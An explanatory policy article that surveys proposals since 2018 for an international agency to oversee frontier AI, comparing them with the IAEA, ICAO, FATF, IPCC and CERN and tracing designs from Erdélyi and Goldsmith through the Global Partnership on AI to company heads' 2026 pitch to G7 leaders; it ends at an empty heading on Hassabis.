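# Proposals for an international frontier AI agency since 2018

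## What an international AI agency would be

An international AI agency is a standing body that several states create and give its own task concerning artificial intelligence. Since 2018, scholars, companies, UN officials and heads of government have proposed dozens of them, ranging from discussion forums to inspectorates with the power to halt a project. The more ambitious proposals address who outside a country could inspect or stop a company or government that is building a dangerous AI system there.

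As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect or restrict the developers of the most capable AI systems. Governments can regulate developers on their own territory, and some can put pressure on foreign ones, for instance by controlling exports of the specialised chips that AI needs. In 2026, more than 20 governments asked UN members to explore an international institution for the most capable systems.

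*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) for the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions in its current version. The count is generous because it includes informal clubs of states, research centres, schemes for sharing AI's benefits and a regional agency for the European Union. Only some of these bodies would carry out inspections. The count also mostly leaves out plans to give existing organisations responsibility for AI, and it omits proposals made after the review. Maas and Villalobos caution that states have lately tended to extend old rules or adapt old organisations rather than found new ones. The number of proposals is good evidence of interest among the people who write them, but it does not measure interest among governments.

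### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Systems that were at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it, so an agency responsible for frontier AI needs a way to update which systems it covers.

Developers produce such systems by training, a long run of calculations that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. *Training compute* is the total number of those calculations, measured in *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s measures hardware speed as the number of such operations per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, performs 10²² FLOP, and ten thousand such chips perform 10²⁶ in the same time. Regulators like training compute because they can estimate it before a model exists, from the number of chips and the planned length of the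 run, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

An agency's *mandate* consists of the tasks and powers its founders give it. Its *trigger* is the condition that brings a system, a developer or a state under its authority. Some designs use a compute threshold, which is a stated amount of training compute or computing hardware. Others use a capability threshold, which depends on what a system can do in tests. *Verification* means that other parties check whether a state or developer is keeping its commitments.

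### The bodies that proposers copy

Most proposals draw on existing institutions, and the model for a body that inspects is usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, the IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to military use. Its inspectors go where a state has agreed to admit them, and its board reports violations to the UN Security Council.

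The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which dates from a 1944 convention, helps governments agree on technical standards, which each government then writes into its own regulations. It also audits how well its 193 member states oversee aviation. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, those audits do not cover airlines or airports.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issues recommendations on how governments should combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries assess how well each government follows the recommendations, and the FATF publicly lists the countries with the most serious failings.

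The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the state of climate science for governments. It does not set rules or carry out inspections. Maas and Villalobos quote its mantra of being "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory that a group of states funds and runs jointly. It is cited in proposals for countries to build or study AI together. In *The Economist* article *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, Siegele names CERN, ICAO and the IAEA as the preferred templates for an AI body. Siegele also notes that two of them began modestly, CERN in unused university offices in Copenhagen and the IAEA in a Vienna hotel, where it stayed until 1979.

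These models do very different jobs, and people who agree that the world needs "an AI agency" may have different ones in mind. Nabil notes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, favoured something like CERN, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured something like the IAEA. A laboratory modelled on CERN could do excellent safety research without having the right to enter anyone else's data centre. Many proposals mix the models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds several designs that combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the IAEA for inspection and technical assistance and on the IPCC for scientific assessment.

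### Six questions to put to any proposal

Because the label settles so little, a reader needs to ask the same things of each design:

1. What would the agency do?
2. What triggers its powers?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. How does it check?
5. What does it do about violators, and about states that stay outside?
6. What does the design take for granted?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows why a broad mandate is of little use if the conditions for using it are seldom met. Its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that their work requires, but only for projects that the agency assists or where the states concerned have asked for safeguards. Inspections therefore depend on consent, which most countries give through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements.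 Routine inspections under these agreements focus on the points in a facility through which nuclear material is expected to flow.

AI has no trigger quite as convenient. Training compute can be known in advance, but it gives little indication of what the model will do. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but no one can run it until the system, or much of it, has been built.

Nuclear safeguards bind some states more than others. IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* distinguishes three kinds of agreement. NPT members without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards, while states outside the treaty accept safeguards on specific items. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states make "voluntary offers", which cover what they choose to put forward. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading frontier AI developers. An AI agency that copied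 this arrangement exactly would have its weakest rights in the countries where it most needed them.

ICAO and the FATF deal with governments and leave companies to national regulators. ICAO says that implementing its standards is a sovereign responsibility of state authorities. Under this arrangement, an agency doesn't have to inspect thousands of firms, but it depends on national regulators who may be weak or reluctant to act against a national champion.

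An inspecting agency can count things or judge institutions. The IAEA says its inspectors compare a facility's records with the state's reports, verify the stock of nuclear material and take environmental samples, and that it uses tamper-proof seals and cameras to monitor facilities between visits. Those methods suit material that a state has declared. To look for hidden material, the agency needed another legal instrument, the Additional Protocol. Its board approved the model text only in May 1997, forty years after the agency was founded. The protocol gives inspectors access to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, usually at 24 hours' notice and in some cases at two hours' notice. States may decline it. According to the IAEA's *Legally bound*, 135 of the 181 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force had also brought a protocol into force. An AI agency would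 likewise need more than the methods it uses to check reported training runs if it wanted to find unreported ones.

Judging institutions is slower, and it can expose weak oversight. ICAO's auditors work through standard questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing and surveillance, and each failure lowers the state's score for "effective implementation". In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, the average score was 68.67 per cent. Of the eight elements that ICAO expects in a national oversight system, states scored lowest on resolving safety problems they had already identified (57.14 per cent) and next lowest on continuing surveillance of the operators they had licensed (63.07 per cent).

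The FATF once concentrated on whether countries had the right laws, but it similarly found that laws were not enough and made effectiveness the main test. Under the procedure in FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the assessed country must prove that its system works and has no say in choosing the assessors, and the other members can overturn a draft rating only by consensus. But a full evaluation takes up to 18 months, and in that time AI developers can release several generations of frontier models.

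The IAEA has less power over violators than its reputation as a nuclear policeman suggests. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the board can suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the agency can suspend the state's privileges of membership. The Statute does not give the agency power to close a plant by force. Stronger action is up to the Security Council or individual governments, whose resolve varies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives the example of Iran, whose illegal nuclear programme came to light in 2002. Sanctions and the 2015 nuclear deal followed, and then the United States withdrew from the deal.

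ICAO's members can suspend a defaulting state's vote. According to ICAO, they also undertake to bar an airline from their airspace if ICAO's council finds that it is defying a final ruling in a dispute. The airspace ban matters more, because it takes away something the airline needs. The FATF's penalties work in much the same way. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor, reports that the FATF calls on its members to apply extra scrutiny to dealings with every blacklisted country, and counter-measures in the gravest cases, which in June 2026 included North Korea. These penalties can affect governments outside the FATF, because their banks want to do business with banks inside it. The proposals differ considerably on whether access to chips, AI services or markets could give an AI agency similar leverage over outsiders.

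A design's assumptions are the hardest part to identify because authors seldom list them. An "IAEA for AI" rests on the assumptions that dangerous projects depend on something physical and scarce enough to count, and that governments broadly agree on what they are trying to prevent. Nabil doubts both. He argues that data, algorithms and expertise are easier to obtain than fissile material and nuclear know-how, and that states agree about the danger of nuclear proliferation but not about the long-term danger of AI. His argument about disagreement applies to AI systems at every level, but his argument about access is weaker for frontier systems, which need very large data centres for training, than for systems some way behind.

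Modeling an AI agency on the IPCC assumes that the science is mature enough to assess. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts's objection that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC's creation, and that experts agree far less about some AI risks.

### What each kind of document can show

The proposals come as public calls, official studies, research and legal blueprints, and draft treaties, and these are not interchangeable as evidence.

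A public call for an agency shows what its author is willing to endorse, but it can leave out every difficult detail. In 2023, for example, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Their endorsement carries some weight because the agency would regulate their own company, though making it requires little of them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. People can back an IAEA for AI without settling which countries must admit inspectors or what the inspectors would look for.

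Official studies, such as those from UN advisory bodies, show what an appointed group could agree to publish. If a study does not recommend a strong agency, the members may have thought one unwise or failed to agree, and the text often does not say which.

The test of a blueprint is whether its design is coherent. For example, the agency must be able to get the information it needs to make decisions, and states must gain enough from membership to accept inspections. A coherent blueprint can still describe an agency that no government wants.

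Drafting a treaty requires specific decisions. The IAEA Statute, for example, takes effect once eighteen states have ratified it, including at least three of five named powers. It reserves seats on the Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and it lets a member leave by written notice after five years. Anyone drafting an equivalent for AI has to decide which countries the treaty needs, how much computing power is too much, and how easily a member can leave. The draft then shows what the obligations would look like, though if it was written privately, no state has negotiated its terms.

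States show what they accept only through their actions, by whether they ratify agreements, pay, change their laws and admit inspectors. Even long-standing members of an uncontroversial regime can delay oversight. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten safety oversight activities at the request of the states concerned, although hardly any government disputes the dangers in aviation.

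## Legal and policy designs before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the later proposals for an international agency address systems of that kind. The lawyers and policy researchers who wrote before then worried mainly about AI that companies and governments were already using or would soon use, such as biased decision software, self-driving cars, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They wanted a place where governments could agree on rules, and they paid little attention to inspecting developers.

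### A forum that could become a regulator

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). Trager and co-authors proposed a different IAIO in 2023, which would certify states.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith started from the conflicts between national rules. An AI product made in one country affects people in others. If the countries regulate it differently, anyone subject to both sets of rules may face conflicting requirements, and neither government can do much about the other's law. Pressure for common rules then builds. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted governments to start talking before that point, because a government that has already adopted its own policy may be hurt politically by withdrawing it.

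Erdélyi and Goldsmith then had to decide how strong the organisation should be. They used a definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call law "hard" if it is precise and legally binding and gives a third party the authority to interpret and enforce it, and "soft" if it is weaker on any of these counts. They compared hard and soft law on commitment, delegation of authority, control of information, bargaining costs, administration and the handling of uncertainty.

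Erdélyi and Goldsmith found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a body with authority to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better than a weaker one. Violations would be hard to detect, and states would be tempted to cheat because AI could shift power between them. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended a weaker organisation because they thought governments would not yet agree to a strong one. Military AI touches national security, where states are most reluctant to give up authority, and states also tend to guard information about technologies this important. Nobody could say with confidence what the problems would be, and a binding agreement looked remote while unregulated products were already reaching the public.

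The International Artificial Intelligence Organisation (IAIO) that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018 would begin as an informal grouping of governments with a small administration. It would bring in experts from companies and universities and issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. If enough states later agreed, it could become a formal organisation with binding rules. The precedent was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a loose arrangement of 1947 that became the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not insist that the IAIO become a formal organisation, and they also cited the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has done well as an informal body.

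The weakness of this path is that Erdélyi and Goldsmith made the organisation's progress depend on expertise and political consensus, and named no event in AI itself, such as a serious accident or a system passing some test, that would force a decision. Such changes can be slow, and the GATT took 48 years to become the WTO. Without a trigger, the IAIO could remain a discussion forum while AI became much more dangerous.

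By 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less sure that the world needed a new body. They had seen a gap in 2018, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an extended version of their paper, identified several initiatives that might do the IAIO's job. These included the AI Policy Observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies; the AI work of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency; a roundtable in Dubai; and a partnership that Canada and France were setting up. They argued that if one of these could take on the role, adding another institution would be counterproductive. They still wanted an intergovernmental organisation in charge, partly to keep open the option of stronger powers. The OECD had the best record of setting standards, but to lead, it would need a way to represent non-member countries.

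### Bodies to coordinate other bodies

A group of researchers at Cambridge and Oxford took a proposal directly to the UN. The Secretary-General had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as its chairs, and Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), urged it to consider a dedicated, well-funded UN regime for AI. They left the legal form open. It could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the WTO, or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme. They were more definite about its parts:

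- A *coordinator and catalyser of international AI law* would bring together the rules that bodies for shipping, road traffic and cybercrime were already writing, and would start treaties on neglected subjects. The model was the UN Environment Programme, which helped bring about the 1985 convention on the ozone layer.
- An *Intergovernmental Panel on AI* would measure and forecast what AI systems could do and how they affected society, for instance through employment. It would publish an assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues.
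- A *UN AI Research Organisation* would use pooled government money to build AI for public purposes, such as the UN's development goals. It would also do basic research on improving AI techniques in as safe a setting as possible.

Kemp and colleagues suggested that companies, civil society or other groups might vote alongside states. They took the idea from the International Labour Organization (ILO), where employers and workers have votes as well as governments. Including these groups would give the regime expertise that governments lack, but also give developers a formal say in the rules that govern them.

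The High-level Panel's June 2019 report called on the UN to facilitate a "global commitment for digital cooperation" by 2020, according to IISD (2019). This is much looser than a dedicated AI regime.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, and Gary Marchant, a law professor, thought there were already plenty of AI initiatives but nobody keeping track of them. In 2015 they had suggested "governance coordinating committees" for new technologies, at first with the United States in mind. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) extended the idea to a global committee with national and regional counterparts. The committee would collect information on every significant effort to govern AI, point out gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems, and score existing programmes against their own goals. It would also bring interested parties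 together to negotiate over issues nobody was dealing with. It could sit inside the UN or be a new non-governmental organisation.

It would begin with a Global Congress, held in a fairly neutral country, on AI systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Delegates would set preliminary guidelines on when developers may release such a system, what tests it must pass first, and where no one should use it. Wallach and Marchant wanted the meeting to be global because companies and institutions in Europe and North America were writing most of the standards, while China, Africa, the Arab world and Latin America had little part in the discussion.

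Wallach later worked on a version for heads of government. In a 2020 policy brief, Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi proposed a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which would plan and coordinate how states reduce the risks of AI. The review for the Institute for Law & AI classes it as an expansion of an existing institution. Its main attraction is that the leaders of the United States and China already meet at the G20, so nobody would have to persuade them to join a new organization. But the G20 has no permanent staff, and its leaders' statements are not binding.

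The barrister Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* (2018) is largely about who should answer for harm that AI causes, whether AI could ever have rights, and who should write the rules for it. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, Turner's model for international regulation was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's system of addresses. ICANN works mainly through contracts. A company that wants to run a top-level domain needs an agreement with ICANN and can lose the domain by breaking the terms. ICANN can impose these terms because everyone uses the same address system. AI developers do not need a comparable agreement to operate, so an "ICANN for AI" could hold consultations but would lack ICANN's leverage unless governments created such a requirement.

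### Existential risk and artificial general intelligence

Fewer authors wrote about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article in the *International Community Law Review* examined the UN's capability to manage these risks, with a focus on AI. When the UN Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose binding measures on any state without that state's consent, which the IAEA normally needs. A new AI body would lack this power. However, the United States and China are permanent members of the Council, and either can veto action against its own developers.

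*Beyond MAD?*, a 2018 article by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the UN to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human ability across most intellectual tasks. The article appeared in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared that countries would endanger global stability by racing to build AGI first, as they had raced for nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, states would treat AGI as a shared humanitarian goal with no strategic purpose, and a special UN agency would oversee its development.

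This is much closer to the frontier proposals of 2023 and after than anything in the 2018 IAIO proposal. It also raises the hardest question about verification, because a state could ratify such a treaty and continue a secret programme, and in 2018 there was no agreed way to tell an AGI project from any other large AI project. The agency would have to persuade the leading states that a shared AGI was worth more to them than one they controlled, while each suspected the others of cheating.

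### Triggers, checks and penalties

None of the coordinating designs has a compute threshold or any other numerical trigger. Kemp and colleagues proposed that their panel report, and the regime review its principles, every three years, regardless of progress in AI. Wallach and Marchant came closest to a trigger, since the guidelines for their Global Congress would depend on how opaque a system was and where it was meant to be used. The AGI treaty would apply to a type of AI but doesn't define that type numerically.

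This was sensible because most of these proposals addressed harms that depend far more on how people use a system than on its size. A small program that sorts loan applications can discriminate as badly as a large one, but a compute threshold would miss the small one. The same reasoning leaves a gap for frontier AI, where the worry is what a system can do before anyone has put it to a particular use.

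Erdélyi and Goldsmith mentioned existential threats in passing. Kemp and colleagues warned that a machine performing as well as an average human on most cognitive and economic tasks could do catastrophic damage, by accident or through misuse, if its values did not match society's. They thought these long-term effects could be far greater than AI's other effects. The bodies they proposed would forecast the development of such a machine and research safer techniques, but none would have the authority to stop others from building one.

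The designs mostly address states. The 2018 IAIO would advise governments, which could ignore it, and the G20 committee would depend on its members keeping their commitments. The proposal by Kemp and colleagues would work through treaties, which bind only the states that join them. Wallach and Marchant aimed more directly at companies and researchers, who would adopt codes voluntarily.

These proposals give little attention to verification. The IAIO proposal includes no inspectors, although it anticipates a later treaty requiring states to share more information. The panel proposed by Kemp and colleagues would need data that companies hold, but they noted only that its access to information "needs careful design". Wallach and Marchant's committee would evaluate governance programmes, which is useful, but a programme could score well even if no one had tested the AI systems it covers.

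Wallach and Marchant had the most practical ideas on penalties. A voluntary code is soft law, so no regulator can enforce it directly, but they listed several ways to enforce it indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a company's failure to keep a public commitment as a deceptive business practice, so it can punish a company that signs an AI code and then breaks it. In a lawsuit over an injury, a company can cite its compliance with the code as evidence of reasonable care, and the injured person can cite a failure to comply as evidence against the company. Governments and large firms can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't comply. Insurers can make compliance a condition of cover, as some were starting to do for nanotechnology, and journals and research funders can set similar conditions.

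These methods could work without a treaty. But the trade commission can act only against a company that has made a promise, so the firms with the most to hide could avoid action by signing nothing. The other penalties apply only if a company has injured someone or needs customers, insurance or grants. Hardly any of them would affect a government developing AI for its own military.

The coordinating proposals also depend on having enough time. The IAIO was to build consensus first and acquire powers later, and the coordinating committees would need existing institutions to trust them. Wallach and Marchant expected some resistance, because institutions compete with one another and will not join a body that seems likely to take over their ideas and authority. Their committee would have to offer services that these institutions could not provide themselves. They left open who would pay for it,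 how many staff it would have, and who would judge its work.

### Doubts about a new central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp all signed the 2019 submission asking the UN for a dedicated regime. Their 2020 paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, climate and other agreements to set out the case against one.

Cihon and colleagues also worried that a central organisation would be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues added that talks on new technologies tend to be hardest when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both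 are true of AI. The trade figures are weaker evidence than they look, though, because they mainly show that large negotiations are slow, and talks among 125 governments would probably be slow without a central organisation too.

Cihon and colleagues also thought that a central body could be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and it may be unable to adapt as AI changes. The ILO, for example, struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. An AI organisation that failed in public could discredit better plans that came later, and one that survived without achieving anything could block them. They called a badly designed institution that nobody could get rid of "a fate worse than fragmentation". To guard against this, they suggested measures such as expiry dates for rules, regular renegotiation and a structure that can grow in modules.

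Their most awkward doubt is whether an AI agency can have both strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States announced its withdrawal anyway. The states that lead in AI are also among those most likely to resist global rules on it. An agency with strict rules might therefore lose the members it most needs, and one that keeps them might have little power over them.

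Cihon and colleagues left open the option of a central body, but recommended watching whether existing institutions began to work together before taking the risk of creating one. Scattered institutions also have drawbacks, especially for poorer countries and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

### From an international panel to the Global Partnership on AI

Governments built one of the designs of this period, in a much altered form. On 7 June 2018, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Canada and France, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Canada published a mandate for it that December. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reports that the panel was modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate-science body.

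The mandate, published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, gave the panel no regulatory power. Experts would analyse AI's effects on the economy, human rights, geopolitics and culture to guide policy. They would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", which would have made it difficult for them to issue a warning that no government wanted.

The draft structure of May 2019 was a little stronger. Under the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a plenary of experts, supported by an independent secretariat, would meet once a year to produce a report. Participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions, a mild obligation, but one that critics could have held a government to. The accompanying draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial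 Intelligence* (2019), set out shared values, including democracy, human rights and the free market, and called for a review within three years of the launch.

The United States blocked the plan in the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes all three countries. White House officials feared that the panel would hold back American technology companies. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". The Next Web (2020) pointed out that the panel's recommendations would not be binding and that it could not regulate companies. The US objection to even an advisory panel suggests that the government was far from accepting international inspectors.

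Canada and France carried on under a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Macron announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host its secretariat and that centres in Paris and Montreal would support its work, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The United States reversed its position in May 2020. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) attributes the reversal to concern about Chinese influence, and *Artificial intelligence can serve democracy* (2020), a White House op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, presented the partnership as a project of democratic countries. Rivalry with China thus brought in the United States but made a truly global membership less likely.

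Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the partnership on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2020) omits the earlier plan's promise to consider and advance the experts' conclusions. It also omits the annual report on the state of AI, which was the part of the plan most like the IPCC. The partnership would support research and practical projects through four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. None of the groups focused on advanced or dangerous AI systems. In the short term, the partnership would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19.

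Some of this may have been worthwhile, but the partnership had trouble sustaining itself. The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), members failed to negotiate a replacement in 2023, so they extended the agreement by six months. A working group that began with 18 members then met five times and offered two options. The partnership could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Its executive council chose the merger in March 2024. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) found that the partnership had struggled to establish a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, and expected the merger to help with all three.

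The OECD (2024) announced the merger in New Delhi that July. The merged partnership had 44 members. Under the concept note, it follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its main working body, the Plenary, decides by consensus. Experts can propose projects and draft reports, but their work carries the partnership's name only if the Plenary approves it. A single member government can therefore keep a finding it dislikes from appearing under that name. This seriously limits the partnership's ability to assess AI independently, although governments also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

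In 2026 the partnership has 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. New members must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that they can nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Its members include the United States but not China. The idea of an IPCC for AI has moved to the UN, where a new scientific panel with that aim had 40 confirmed members by February 2026 (Daily Tribune, 2026).

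## Calls from AI companies and researchers

After ChatGPT's release, calls for an international AI agency began to appear in newspapers and on company websites. They were much shorter than the earlier academic designs and left most of the details to others.

### A general-purpose agency

An early call came in April 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Anka Reuel, then a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in *The Economist*. They warned about cybercrime, election misinformation and newly designed toxins, and mentioned a possible long-term risk to humanity. They proposed an International Agency for AI (IAAI), a neutral non-profit with support from governments, large technology companies, universities and other non-profits.

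Most of the work that Marcus and Reuel described for the IAAI is research and advice. The agency would develop tools for auditing uses of AI that might be biased, and discuss what the rules for them should be. For example, an employer might give ChatGPT a job candidate's whole file and ask for a judgment, and nobody could guarantee that the answer was unbiased. The agency would also measure how much misinformation was circulating and how much AI was adding to it, and keep experts on call for new developments such as AutoGPT, which let amateurs build AI systems that control other AI systems.

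Marcus and Reuel did not choose between the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and ICAO, which they called a softer model. That choice would determine whether the agency could demand entry to a company's data centre. They also did not specify a trigger, penalties, or who would have the final say if governments and companies disagreed.

Their evidence of support was thin. They cited a poll in which 91 per cent of 13,000 people across 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management, but people can believe that without wanting an international agency. They also wrote that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had said the time for such an agency had come. But according to *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023), Pichai said that week that the world would eventually need international treaties on AI.

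The Reason Foundation, an American think tank, objected in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* that a government with such powers could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This fear has some basis, since Marcus and Reuel wanted the IAAI to consider how to penalise large-scale misinformation.

### OpenAI's "IAEA for superintelligence"

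A month later, on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI might, within ten years, outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The four sentences about an agency are more specific than the *Economist* essay about whom the agency would regulate and what it could do.

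The agency would have authority over "any effort" above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave no figure for either threshold and did not explain who would set or update them. The choice of threshold matters because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is. The three did hope that tracking computing power and energy use would make the agency workable.

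Taken literally, "any effort" includes a government's own projects, even military ones. Covering these would go further than the IAEA's voluntary arrangements with the nuclear-weapon states, and OpenAI's founders did not explain why a military power would agree to it.

The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely a system was deployed, and set security requirements. The list ends with "etc." and does not mention stopping a training run. Limits on deployment would do little about a system that caused harm inside its developer's data centre. The post comes closer to controlling development elsewhere, where it suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit the annual growth of frontier capability, backed by a new organisation, or that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join.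 An annual limit would need an agreed measure of capability, which the post doesn't supply.

OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would "likely" need an international agency "eventually". They suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then put such measures into law. They set no deadline for either step and did not say what conditions would require creating the agency.

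The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This avoids much of the free-speech objection to the IAAI. Companies and open-source projects could build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI's founders considered the risks of 2023 systems similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would probably have had no authority over anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

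They argued that because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and the number of builders is growing quickly, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. These trends would also weaken the inspection agency they proposed. As costs fall, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the dangerous projects, and an agency looking for hidden ones would need some of the same surveillance.

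### The forum that company heads offered the G7

By 2025, Altman sounded less keen on strict oversight. At a US Senate hearing that May, he said a European-style system of prior approval for AI would be disastrous. He was talking about national rules, but an international agency that could restrict deployment would raise a similar problem for developers.

Altman returned to the subject of international oversight in June 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains, France. He called for a forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. The forum would lack the powers to inspect developers, order audits and restrict deployment that OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

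The United States would lead the proposed forum. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a forum for "the different democratic countries" and presents common standards as a path to continued access to frontier models, which would give countries a practical reason to adopt them. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) shows that much of the public account of the lunch came from OpenAI, including Lehane's claim that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea.

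Reports differ on whether the company heads wanted to exclude China from the coalition. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) relays CNBC's account, based on anonymous sources, that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a trade in chips and components that excluded China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) says the company heads wanted to exclude China from the coalition itself, which it likens to a NATO for AI. The narrower version is better supported, because both articles draw on CNBC and the remark they attribute to Amodei concerns trade. But a forum for democratic countries would be very unlikely to include China anyway. China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis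 Hassabis issues call to action* (2026).

The lunch produced no binding commitments. The plan offered access to American models as a reward, but five days before the lunch, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had disabled them worldwide. This showed allies that Washington could withhold access, but it also gave them a reason not to depend on it. PYMNTS notes that Canada and several European governments were already trying to rely less on American technology.

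By mid-July, Altman had described a stronger version in the *Financial Times*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises it as an "IAEA for AI", a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. The label is the same as in 2023, but this forum would rely more on controlling access than on inspection.

### Hassabis's standards body

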